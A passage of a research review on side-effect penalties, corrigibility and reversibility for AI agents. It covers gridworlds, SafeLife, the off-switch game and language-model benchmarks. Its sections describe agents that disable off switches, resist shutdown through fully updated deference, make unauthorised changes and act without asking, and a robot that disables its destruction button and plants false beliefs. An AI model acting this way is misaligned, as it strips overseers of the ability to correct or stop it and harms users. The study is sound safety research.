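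The 2020 paper gives a precise test for this. Remove the task reward, so that the agent gets only the extra reward, and choose a default policy such as doing nothing. If the agent could get more by departing from that policy, it has an incentive to interfere. Take a world with two states, in which the default policy moves from the first to the second and there is no way back. An agent with no task to do will hold on to the first state if

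F(1) > (1 − γ) × F(2),

where F(1) and F(2) are the probabilities that the next task is to reach the first or second state. At γ = 0.99, it interferes unless the second task is at least 100 times as likely as the first.

The repair is to compare the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the beginning, which is called the inaction baseline. The customer would then have eaten the sushi anyway, so its disappearance costs the agent nothing. In the future-task version, a reference agent starts from the state that the default policy would have produced, and both agents attempt the next task. The real agent gets its reward only when both have finished, so task i is worth

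E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))].

The real agent gains nothing by being able to finish sooner than the reference agent. It can match the reference agent by following the default policy, so it has no incentive to depart from that policy. Krakovna and colleagues prove this for deterministic worlds, where the reward also produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

Randomness makes it harder to compare what happens with the agent to what would have happened without it. Suppose somebody walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should let this happen in those cases, but should not break the vase in the other 90 per cent. To do this, it has to know whether the vase would have been broken without it in each case, and an average over all cases isn't enough. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues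 say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

### Undoing its own good work

The inaction baseline creates the opposite problem when the default outcome is bad. In a conveyor-belt world from 2018, a vase will fall and break unless the agent takes it off the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for doing so. Because the vase is broken in the baseline, the agent is penalised at each further step that the vase stays intact. The agent therefore collects its 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

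One way to avoid offsetting is to penalise only irreversible losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so under relative reachability without discounting the agent incurs no penalty for it and has nothing to offset. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli instead proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent then incurs a penalty for the rescue only when it happens. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back on the belt would bring a new penalty.

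This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer have prevented the breakage. The fix is to predict what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and compare that with what would have happened if it had not acted.

Even this repair fails in an example from the 2020 paper. An agent has to leave a house to go to the shops. If it opens the door and doesn't close it, the wind will knock over and break a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted breakage as soon as it opens the door, and nothing it does later can cancel that penalty. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. A penalty that counts gains in options would even discourage closing it,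 since that keeps more options open than doing nothing would.

Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both undo an earlier action, but the designer would want only the first. The stepwise baseline discourages both, while the original inaction baseline can encourage both. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward, so that the agent is rewarded for every state in which the vase is intact instead of once for moving it. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back. This requires the designer to specify which results of the task should last, which is easier than listing every side effect but can still go wrong.

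### SafeLife

These gridworlds each had dozens of states and usually one planned side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks through the grid, creating and destroying living cells. Depending on the level, it earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect its reward. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new yellow cells at random.

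The side-effect score compares where the green cells end up with where they would have been without the agent. It is roughly how much the cells would have to be moved to turn one arrangement into the other, so an agent that disturbs nothing scores zero. Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. A moderate penalty gave the best compromise, but the agents still did a lot of damage, and with larger penalties they tended to do nothing. The sushi problem also appeared on levels with spawners, where the penalty encouraged agents to destroy the spawners so that the grid would stop changing.

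Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks. SafeLife has billions of states, so they couldn't give each one its own random reward. Instead, they let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress its observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain after each action. It then trained on its task for 3.9 million steps while the penalty weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, with some adjustments for the harder tasks. For each task, the researchers generated four sets of eight levels and repeated the training on each set with several random seeds.

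The table compares the result with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

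Surprisingly, the penalty sometimes raised the task reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that it may have guided the agent's learning, since an agent that already behaved optimally couldn't gain from an extra penalty. They tested these agents on the levels used in training, so the table doesn't show how the agents would do on new ones. In separate runs on the easiest task, some agents got a new level in every episode, and every version of the penalty they tried still reduced side effects.

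Penalising changed cells did better on side effects in two of the three tasks without spawners, where leaving every cell alone is nearly the same as leaving the green ones alone. But agents trained with that penalty earned less reward, and in tasks with spawners they usually earned none. The attainable utility agent could move crates around with little penalty because it could put them back.

The finding about random goals only partly carried over to the larger environment. When Turner and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random weighted sum of what the agent observed, side effects fell by 48 per cent on the levels with spawners but hardly changed elsewhere. Four or eight auxiliary functions also worked less well than one, the reverse of the result in the small gridworlds. The researchers had no firm explanation. In a large environment, the method seems to need an auxiliary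 reward that the agent can learn to predict, and the agent often can't do this with a random one.

### Agents that do nothing

All these methods balance the task against the loss of options, and an agent that gives too much weight to its options won't act. In the gridworlds of *Conservative Agency*, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can't earn any more auxiliary reward. The penalty divided by its scale is then 1, and reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ, so the agent never goes there if λ is above 1. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious when the final value of λ was 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

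A designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. During training, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli instead raised λ slowly, so that the agent learned its task before the penalty became large. An agent that faces a large penalty from the start may learn to do nothing.

Lowering λ from a high value is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Wainwright and Eckersley describe a self-driving car that compares each action with doing nothing, and so may stop steering because that is the least disruptive choice. In a related example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car is on a winding road where inaction would always cause a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Using a default such as "follow the road" instead of inaction would solve both problems, but designers have to write one for each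 task.

Kosoy suggested in 2021 that the reference point could be an agent that hands every decision to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this kind of reference is a level of performance to compare the agent with, while the baselines above measure how much the agent has changed the world. A human driver would have kept the car on the road, so a crash would count against the agent even though inaction would also have caused one. This works only if a human could have handled the situation.

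### Language-model agents

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline, because that baseline penalises each effect only once and never penalises inaction. However, the paper aims to penalise only negative changes, and in a 2019 experiment the agent penalised only for losses disabled its off switch.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary values, which would be very hard to compute for such an agent, with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which its scores differ from those of a cautious default action. They also adjust λ during use:

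new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss the designer will accept and η sets the size of each adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a failure and slightly less cautious after a success. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below, if a sufficiently cautious agent is safe. This removes much of the guesswork from choosing λ, but a limit on average losses is weak protection against irreversible ones. If α is 1 per cent, an agent can delete a company's only backup once in 100 steps and still meet the target. Somebody also has to notice each loss for λ to change.

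Other work measures the damage that language-model agents do, but doesn't try to penalise it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies which changes the user has authorised, and a program checks for any others. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs, ranging from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two fitted the description. The models acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of ambiguous cases, although they had been instructed to ask. On the unambiguous tasks, the agents also changed something they shouldn't have in 4.1 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

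The benchmark measures whether actions were permitted, not whether they can be reversed. An unwanted comment on an internal ticket counts as a violation even if it is easy to delete, while an authorised deletion doesn't count even if it is permanent. The benchmark separately reports that 7.6 per cent of runs made unauthorised changes that outsiders could see, such as emails, which are usually hard to take back.

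*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) comes closer to the future-task idea. It studies agents that damage correct work after somebody falsely accuses them of a mistake. After each run, the benchmark replays a fixed list of later events on whatever the agent left behind, and the harm score is the share of those events that fail. This avoids working out every state the agent could still reach, but the score only covers events that the benchmark's designers thought of.

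## Whose options should a cautious agent protect?

The penalties tested in gridworlds mostly measure what the agent itself can still do. An agent that protects its own options has a reason to avoid being switched off. If it disables the switch, its overseers lose the option of shutting it down, possibly for good. An instruction to keep options open therefore needs to specify whose options the agent should protect.

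### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot would leave its off switch enabled. The robot is considering an action with utility U for a human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to maximise her utility.

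A rational human lets the robot act only if U is positive. Waiting is then worth more than the robot's best alternative by

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. It is again the value of information, where the information is the human's decision.

Suppose a robot is about to clear out an attic. Clearing it is worth 10 to the owner if she wants it done, and −20 if the attic holds something she treasures. The table shows the value the robot expects from acting and from waiting, including the case where she makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time.

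| Probability that she wants the attic cleared | Act at once | Wait, she never errs | Wait, she errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which waiting is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

As the robot becomes more certain, it gains less by waiting for the human and tolerates fewer human mistakes. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and is willing to wait only if the human never errs.

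Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model of error, in which the human is less likely to choose wrongly when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess),

where π(U) is the probability that she lets the robot act and π′ is its slope. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choice follows U. The second is what the robot would lose if her choice had nothing to do with U, like a lightning strike that happened to cut the power. Their example of a robot that shouldn't wait is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it.

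In simulations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so a designer can't solve this problem by making it as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss in usefulness is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption and finds that a robot can do best by avoiding shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. For example, suppose a robot wants to install an update on a user's computer. Only the robot knows whether there is a backup, and only the user knows whether the update is compatible with her files. Each is true with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The update is worth −20 if it is incompatible and there is no backup, and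 10 otherwise.

If the robot always asks, she refuses every incompatible update, because allowing one would be worth −5 on average. The result is worth 5 overall. If the robot asks only when there is no backup, the result is worth 7.5, because she can no longer refuse a harmless update. Telling her about the backup would fix this case. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) also shows that limited communication can make the robot defer less often, although communication never lowers their shared payoff.

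### An agent that can learn in other ways

In the original game, the robot learns only whether the human allows one action. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the robot therefore never really learns her preferences, and instead treats her messages as information about them. But a robot that can learn her preferences in other ways has less need of her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and only then decide whether to act.

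Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. In its example, an AI starts with three candidate utility functions and is acting on the first when it sees its programmers approach the off switch. It concludes that the first is wrong and gives the other two equal probability. Its best compromise between them scores 50 under either one. If it shuts down, the humans, who know which function is correct, will reach 70, so shutting down is better than continuing with the compromise.

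The AI can also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which utility function is correct, and then optimise that function. If this scores 95, it is the best choice. It remains the best choice even if a wrong conclusion would score 0, as long as the AI has at least a 74 per cent chance of reaching the right one. Expecting to learn more gave an agent a reason to wait before an irreversible step, but here it gives the AI a reason to resist its overseers.

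The AI had a reason to defer to people only because it believed that they act on the correct utility function, and if they do, watching them is informative. Making it believe that it can't learn the function this way would therefore undermine its reason to defer. If no observation could teach it more, it would act on the average of the candidate utility functions, as any uncertain agent does when it has stopped learning. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI will be about as willing to accept shutdown as one that started with the utility function it will eventually settle on, which matters if that function is wrong.

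### When the agent's uncertainty is about the wrong things

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small mistake can have this effect. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader model behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximize a reward function that only the human knows. In the paper's example, a risky path is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. The human tells the robot which path to take.

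One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it calculates the value of the risky path as 2 + 52θ. This exceeds 1 whatever θ is, so the robot takes the risky path regardless of her instructions or what it has learned about θ. If θ is 1, the result is −50. This happens 5 per cent of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than she could gain in the other cases, since the best possible result is 2. Letting her order a shutdown halfway along the path doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is better.

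Forcing the robot to obey a shutdown order helps. She can tell it to take the safe path and shut it down if it takes the other, and this arrangement is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where she can give the order if it finds a way around. A large reward for shutting down would prevent that, but it would also make a working robot shut itself down. Compensating the robot for exactly what it would lose through shutdown works if the detour would leave it slightly worse off, but fails if the detour would leave it slightly better off.

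These examples all use a wrong reward function, but Carey notes that, with trivial changes to the examples, a wrong prior causes the same problems. If the robot gives the true goal a probability of zero, no evidence will raise that probability.

Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey for a trial period, check how well its model predicts the human's orders, and keep obeying if the model does badly. Carey's counter-example is a robot that can't tell two actions apart. It sees the human choose the good one every time, counts each choice as a correct prediction, and then always does the bad one. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that still works if the rest of the program contains large errors. The robot must also have no incentive to damage or avoid the module.

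Shah, in the discussion under michaelcohen's post, accepts much of this but doesn't find updated deference very compelling. If the agent's candidate goals include the right one and it interprets the evidence correctly, it will learn what people want, and maximising expected utility seems fine even if the agent refuses to shut down. Such an agent would be "aligned but not corrigible" (a corrigible agent accepts correction). Shah mainly doubts whether anybody can meet the two conditions.

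Work on obedience gives his reply some support. *The Veto Variable* summarises a result of Milli and colleagues that, when people make mistakes, an agent acting on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows orders. But designers deciding whether to build such an agent don't know whether it has the right goal. Suppose an agent with the right goal does 10 points better by overruling its overseers, while one with the wrong goal does 1,000 points worse. The designers should then want it to defer unless they are more than 99 per cent sure of its goal. The agent can't make this comparison for them, because it would rely on the same beliefs that may be wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also points out that the agent's deference depends on what other sources of information it has, which may change after the designers have finished building it.

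Another approach is to give the agent a separate reason to keep the switch working. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of utilities that guarantees corrigibility in an adapted off-switch game with private information. The switch counts as working if the agent ends up off after it waits and the human orders it to turn off. The agent no longer has to be unsure of its goal, but the guarantee still depends on implementing these utilities correctly, so Carey's worry about programming errors still applies, though to a smaller part of the system.

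### Pausing when an option would be lost

The off-switch game has one decision, but a useful agent has to act many times before it knows everything its owner wants. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) observes that nobody would want a household robot that had to learn how to paint the walls before it could bake a cake. The paper's agent should begin large plans but pause when the next action would destroy option value, to get more information about its reward function.

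They start from attainable utility preservation and change where the penalty applies. The impact of an action a is the average loss it causes over the possible reward functions R, compared with doing nothing (∅):

impact(a) = E[max(Q_R(∅) − Q_R(a), 0)],

where Q_R(a) is the most the agent could get under R after taking a. The agent then chooses the action with the highest

Q(a) − λ × impact(a).

Because the plan's value Q(a) doesn't include penalties for later steps, this penalty affects only the choice of the next action. An ordinary penalty is part of the reward, so it can deter the agent from starting a plan at all.

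Their test environment is a kitchen in which flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or avocado toast. None of these steps is reversible. In a simplified version, the owner wants either cake or toast, with equal probability, and the right one is worth 1, with γ = 0.98 and λ = 1. Making dough loses neither option, so the agent makes it. Baking a cake would then be worth 0.5 on average, but its impact is 0.49 because it rules out toast, so it scores only 0.01. Doing nothing scores 0.49 because the agent still expects to bake at the next step, so it stops with the dough ready. With an ordinary penalty and λ = 1.1, making dough and then baking would have negative value, and the agent would leave the flour alone.

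The agent faces the same comparison at the next step, so it never bakes anything unless somebody gives it more information, and nobody did in the experiments. Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain that existing methods for acting and learning at the same time required a lot of computation and worked only where preserving options wasn't a concern. They therefore tested whether the agent stops in the right place, but not whether it asks a useful question or resumes work afterwards. They also did not compare their rule with the ordinary penalty.

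They compared seven ways of turning two conflicting reward functions into a distribution. The conflict might arise because Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually chooses cake. Adding the two functions leaves a single reward function, so the agent has no reason to keep both options open and makes whichever food scores higher. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, mixes behaviour that is good under one function with behaviour that is good under the other, in varying proportions, and infers reward functions that would explain each mixture.

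When one function rewarded toast and the other rewarded cake much less, this method and a variant of it were the most reliable at stopping with dough, though they sometimes did nothing. In the simplified kitchen, if cake is worth only 0.01 under its function, making toast has an impact of about 0.005 and scores 0.495, slightly more than waiting. The agent therefore makes toast, even though it still thinks the owner is equally likely to want cake.

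The choice of distribution also determines which options the agent protects. In another test, one function gave 3 to cake, the other gave 3 to toast, and both gave 1 to pasta. Multitask Inverse Reward Design made dough, giving up pasta, because neither function leads an agent to make pasta. Methods that allowed for mistakes in individual values kept the flour, because the values for both cake and toast might be wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues regard this as an unavoidable trade-off between trusting the two functions enough to act and protecting goals that neither favours.

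The rule measures the agent's own ability to earn each reward. The penalty would therefore be the same if a person in the kitchen could turn the dough into toast herself, or if she needed the flour for something the robot can't cook.

### Counting what other people can do

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward the agent for what others can achieve once it has finished. When the agent reaches a terminal state s, it receives its own final reward, weighted by α₁, plus

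γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s),

where each V is a possible value function, giving the total reward that somebody can expect from s onwards. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients" that set how much the agent counts itself and others. With α₂ at 0 the agent is selfish, and with α₁ at 0 it ignores its own task.

The bonus comes only at the end, so an agent that expects a bad one may try never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step gives the agent negative reward, future reward isn't discounted and the agent can always reach an end. In another version, the agent shares in other people's rewards while it works. An agent that has finished with a tool but is still carrying it would have a reason to put it back, because somebody else may be waiting for it.

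The agent needs a source for the value functions. Du and colleagues (2020) avoided this requirement by having an assistant maximise a person's empowerment, which measures how much her actions influence the states she reaches later. The assistant can do this without knowing what she wants. However, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that such work usually considers an assistant alone with its user, and they add a bystander.

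In the 5×5 gridworlds, a user and a bystander each walk to their own goals, and boxes block their way. The assistant can move boxes but is trained to help only the user. For each set of abilities, the table shows how often, across 100 generated layouts, the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
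|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that serves the user's inferred goal will freeze the bystander, if it can, to keep her out of the user's way. The empowerment calculation models the bystander as moving at random, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this removes the incentive to freeze her. The lower figure of 27 per cent may therefore result more from this modelling assumption than from any concern for her.

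Some of the harm is a failure to help. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the assistant leaves her there because the user never needs to go to that corner. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed her, but she would have lost nothing compared with having no assistant at all.

Turner's idea of non-obstruction uses that second kind of comparison. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal in the set, people who had that goal would do at least as well with the AI switched on as with it off:

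V(goal, AI on) ≥ V(goal, AI off).

The AI doesn't have to know which goal people have, and it may favour some goals as long as it makes no goal harder to achieve. The comparison also includes how people would respond to the AI, so an AI that misled people into wasting their options could fail the test even if it didn't physically remove any.

The most recent proposal considers many people at once. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals she could attain:

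I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where C(g) is her discounted probability of attaining goal g and ζ is above 1. Someone who can choose among eight goals and be sure of any one of them has 3 bits. With ζ at 2, which they prefer, four goals with a 50 per cent chance each count for no more than one certain goal. They then combine people's power as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. If ξ is 1, reducing one person from two options to one can't be made up for by giving a second person, who also had two, any number of new ones.

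### When people's options conflict

The formula in *Be Considerate* treats two people with different goals the same way as one person with two possible goals. The two cases are very different for an agent deciding whether to wait. An agent that is unsure what one person wants can keep both options open until it finds out, but when two people want incompatible things, it may have to choose even if it already knows everything about them.

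Suppose a robot has to bolt a shared machine to the floor permanently. It can leave the machine where it stands, put it next to Ann, or put it halfway between Ann and Ben. If the robot were switched off, the machine would stay where it is. The table gives the number of goals each person could be sure of attaining under each option.

| Place | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Where it stands | 8 | 3 |
| Next to Ann | 14 | 1 |
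| Halfway | 5 | 5 |

We can take these numbers as each person's value in the formulas of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, and their logarithms as each person's empowerment.

| What the robot protects | Where it puts the machine |
|---|---|
| Ann's empowerment alone | Next to Ann |
| The average value | Next to Ann |
| The value of whoever is worst off | Halfway |
| The average value, with no credit for gains | Where it stands |
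| Every goal, by non-obstruction | Where it stands |
| The sum of both people's empowerment | Halfway |
| Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, with ξ = 1 | Halfway |

The fourth row shows a version from *Be Considerate* that rewards the agent for avoiding losses but not for creating gains. It agrees with non-obstruction here, but it is only a score, so a large enough task reward could outweigh Ben's loss. Non-obstruction rules out any loss, so it protects the existing distribution of options, including any unfairness in it. With enough people and goals, it may also leave the robot nothing useful to do.

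Adding up empowerment narrowly favours the halfway position, with 4.64 bits against 4.58 for leaving the machine where it is. Yang and colleagues tested an assistant guided by such a sum in 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased her empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less. They weighted the two people equally and note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

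Wherever the machine goes, it closes some options, so none of these rules resolves the conflict by keeping more options open. Each rule depends on a judgement about how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, and more information about Ann and Ben's goals would not settle that judgement.

Heitzig and Potham derive several other consequences of their objective, though they have not yet tested it in experiments. Their robot asks for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order. In one example, a person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and her discount factor is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. One confirmation raises it to 0.96, and a second lowers it slightly because she is more likely to answer wrongly at some point and have to start again. They also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs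 about one another if this helped them coordinate and attain more of their goals.

Their robot usually lets people pause it, unless they would lose too much power in the meantime, but for most settings of the model it disables a button that would destroy it. Destruction would permanently deprive people of its help, so the robot counts protecting itself as protecting their options. It relies on its own estimate of how much its help adds to their power, and if that estimate is too high, it will prevent people from destroying it even when they would be better off without it.

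## How can a working AI agent tell what cannot be undone?

Every method for protecting options, whether the agent's own or other people's, needs an estimate of which options an action will close off. A program can calculate this in a gridworld from a complete list of states, but an agent working with real files, machines or customers has no such list. Since every action changes some detail permanently, the agent has to know which features of the world matter and then judge whether it could restore them.

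### A bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) describes a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. In its way is a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool. Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people wanted from the bucket.

| What people care about | Example | Can the robot undo the kick? |
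|---|---|---|
| Roughly how much water there is | An ordinary bucket of water | Yes, by refilling the bucket from the pool |
| The exact balance of salts | Water prepared for an industrial process | Only with a lot of difficult work |
| That particular water | The last bath of somebody's late husband | No |

Let f(s) be the features of state s that matter. An action taken in s is reversible relative to f if the agent can afterwards reach some state x with f(x) = f(s). The definition by reachability, which requires a return to s itself, is the special case in which every detail of the state is a feature. Removing a feature from f can only add acceptable end states, so it cannot lower the agent's best chance of reaching one. A designer who leaves out enough features can therefore make any action count as reversible.

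Armstrong argues that a robot can't make a general policy of avoiding whatever it is unsure about, as it would by going round the bucket. Almost any action does irreparable harm according to some utility function, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. He concludes that a useful measure of irreversibility has to include at least part of what people value.

Several researchers disputed this in the comments under the post. Turner said that attainable utility preservation gives very little weight to literal reversibility. He expected the robot to go round the bucket because kicking it would disturb most auxiliary goals. michaelcohen argued that most utility functions don't depend on particular atoms, and that when the water is useful, the loss is roughly the cost of replacing it. An expensive mixture would therefore get more protection than a cheap one, even if nobody told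 the robot what people want.

That may well work for the industrial water, but replacement cost doesn't reflect a bucket's sentimental value. Krakovna pointed out that a measure with no information about values gives the same penalty for kicking either kind of bucket. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said a measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful. But she and Armstrong agreed that the agent needs less information than it would to learn human values in full. People with very different values can agree on what counts as a low impact, and how they have arranged their surroundings is evidence of what they want to keep.

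### Learning a way back

Before language models could use tools, researchers mostly had agents learn from experience what they could not undo. One practical motive was that when a robot is learning a task, somebody has to put everything back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return to the starting conditions for another attempt.

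The reset policy also works as a warning system. As it learns, it estimates Q_reset(s, a), the total reset reward it can expect if the agent takes action a in state s. If it earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this estimate is the probability of getting back. The agent may carry out an action proposed by the forward policy only if

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min,

where Q_min is a threshold chosen by the designer. Otherwise the reset policy takes over before the action happens. If it fails to get back after N attempts, the agent treats its state as irreversible and asks for a manual reset. That is only a rule of thumb, since a better policy might have found a way back.

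In a small gridworld, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without increasing the time needed to solve the task. Eysenbach and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that can push a puck out of its own reach. The arm eventually earned the same reward as an ordinary learner, with half as many manual resets. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as an ordinary learner and earned more reward, probably because it spent less time at the bottom waiting to be reset.

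The method's main weakness is that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset. This is tolerable when the danger is a puck out of reach, but not when a single visit is a disaster. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block off a table.

Armstrong's problem recurs in defining a successful reset. For the puck task, Eysenbach and colleagues reward the reset policy according to the puck's distance from its starting point, so a scratched puck in the right place would count as a complete recovery. For the runner, they use its distance from the start and whether it is standing. These features are sensible for the tasks, but the researchers chose them, and the agent had no way to discover whether anything else mattered.

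### Which came first?

A second method, from *There Is No Turning Back*, estimates reversibility from the order of events, so the agent doesn't have to practise going back. Ferret (2021) explains the idea in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* with a falling glass and a falling rubber ball. The glass is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor. The ball bounces back up, so a randomly chosen pair of moments is about as likely to show it on the floor first as in the air first.

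The method takes pairs of observations from the agent's past experience, no more than a fixed number of steps apart, and shuffles each pair. A neural network then learns to predict which observation came first. If the network assigns a very high probability to one order, the agent treats the change as irreversible. Nobody has to label any actions, because the correct order is known from the recorded times.

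*There Is No Turning Back* proves a link between order and reversibility. For an action that takes the agent from s to s′, let φ̄ be the probability that s comes after s′ when both appear in the same run, averaged over the possible results s′. If the agent follows policy π, then

φ̄ ≥ ½ × (probability that π returns to s).

A score of 0.05 therefore means the agent has at most a 10 per cent chance of returning under the policy it was following. A different policy might still let it return.

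The agent can use the prediction either to subtract a penalty from the reward for actions that look irreversible or to reject those actions and choose again. An agent that used rejection learned to reach a goal across a lawn without ever stepping on the grass, though it learned more slowly. In a pole-balancing task capped at 50,000 steps, an agent that moved at random but rejected actions that seemed irreversible reached the cap when the rejection threshold was set suitably. Two standard learning algorithms lasted 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The network that made the predictions had learned only from random attempts that lasted 20 steps on average.

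Rejecting all irreversible actions would be a mistake in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Only about 1 per cent of actions in the game are irreversible, but Ferret estimates that around half the levels can't be solved without one, for instance because a target lies next to a wall. The agent penalised for irreversible actions solved nearly all of 1,000 levels, so it must have taken such actions when they were worth it.

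The method fails when the agent has fixed habits. Suppose a warehouse robot always charges its battery before it visits the loading bay. The network will learn that the charger comes first and may conclude that the robot can't drive back to it. *There Is No Turning Back* reduces this risk by assuming that the agent's policy keeps changing and stays partly random. If the policy takes every action with probability at least ρ, then an action that the agent can undo in K steps has

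φ̄ ≥ ρᴷ/2.

This guarantee is weak when an action takes many moves to undo. In one Sokoban example, a push against a wall takes 17 moves to undo. With four equally likely moves, the guaranteed score is about 3 in 100 billion, too small for an agent to distinguish from zero with any threshold. But in the experiments, the estimates closely matched the true reversibility of Sokoban moves, so the network did much better than the theorem guarantees.

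A visible clock, or anything else in the picture that always changes in one direction, would also reveal the order of every pair of pictures and make every action look irreversible. The same thing happened when Ofer added a log of past actions to each state. The designer has to hide the clock from the network, which is again a choice of features.

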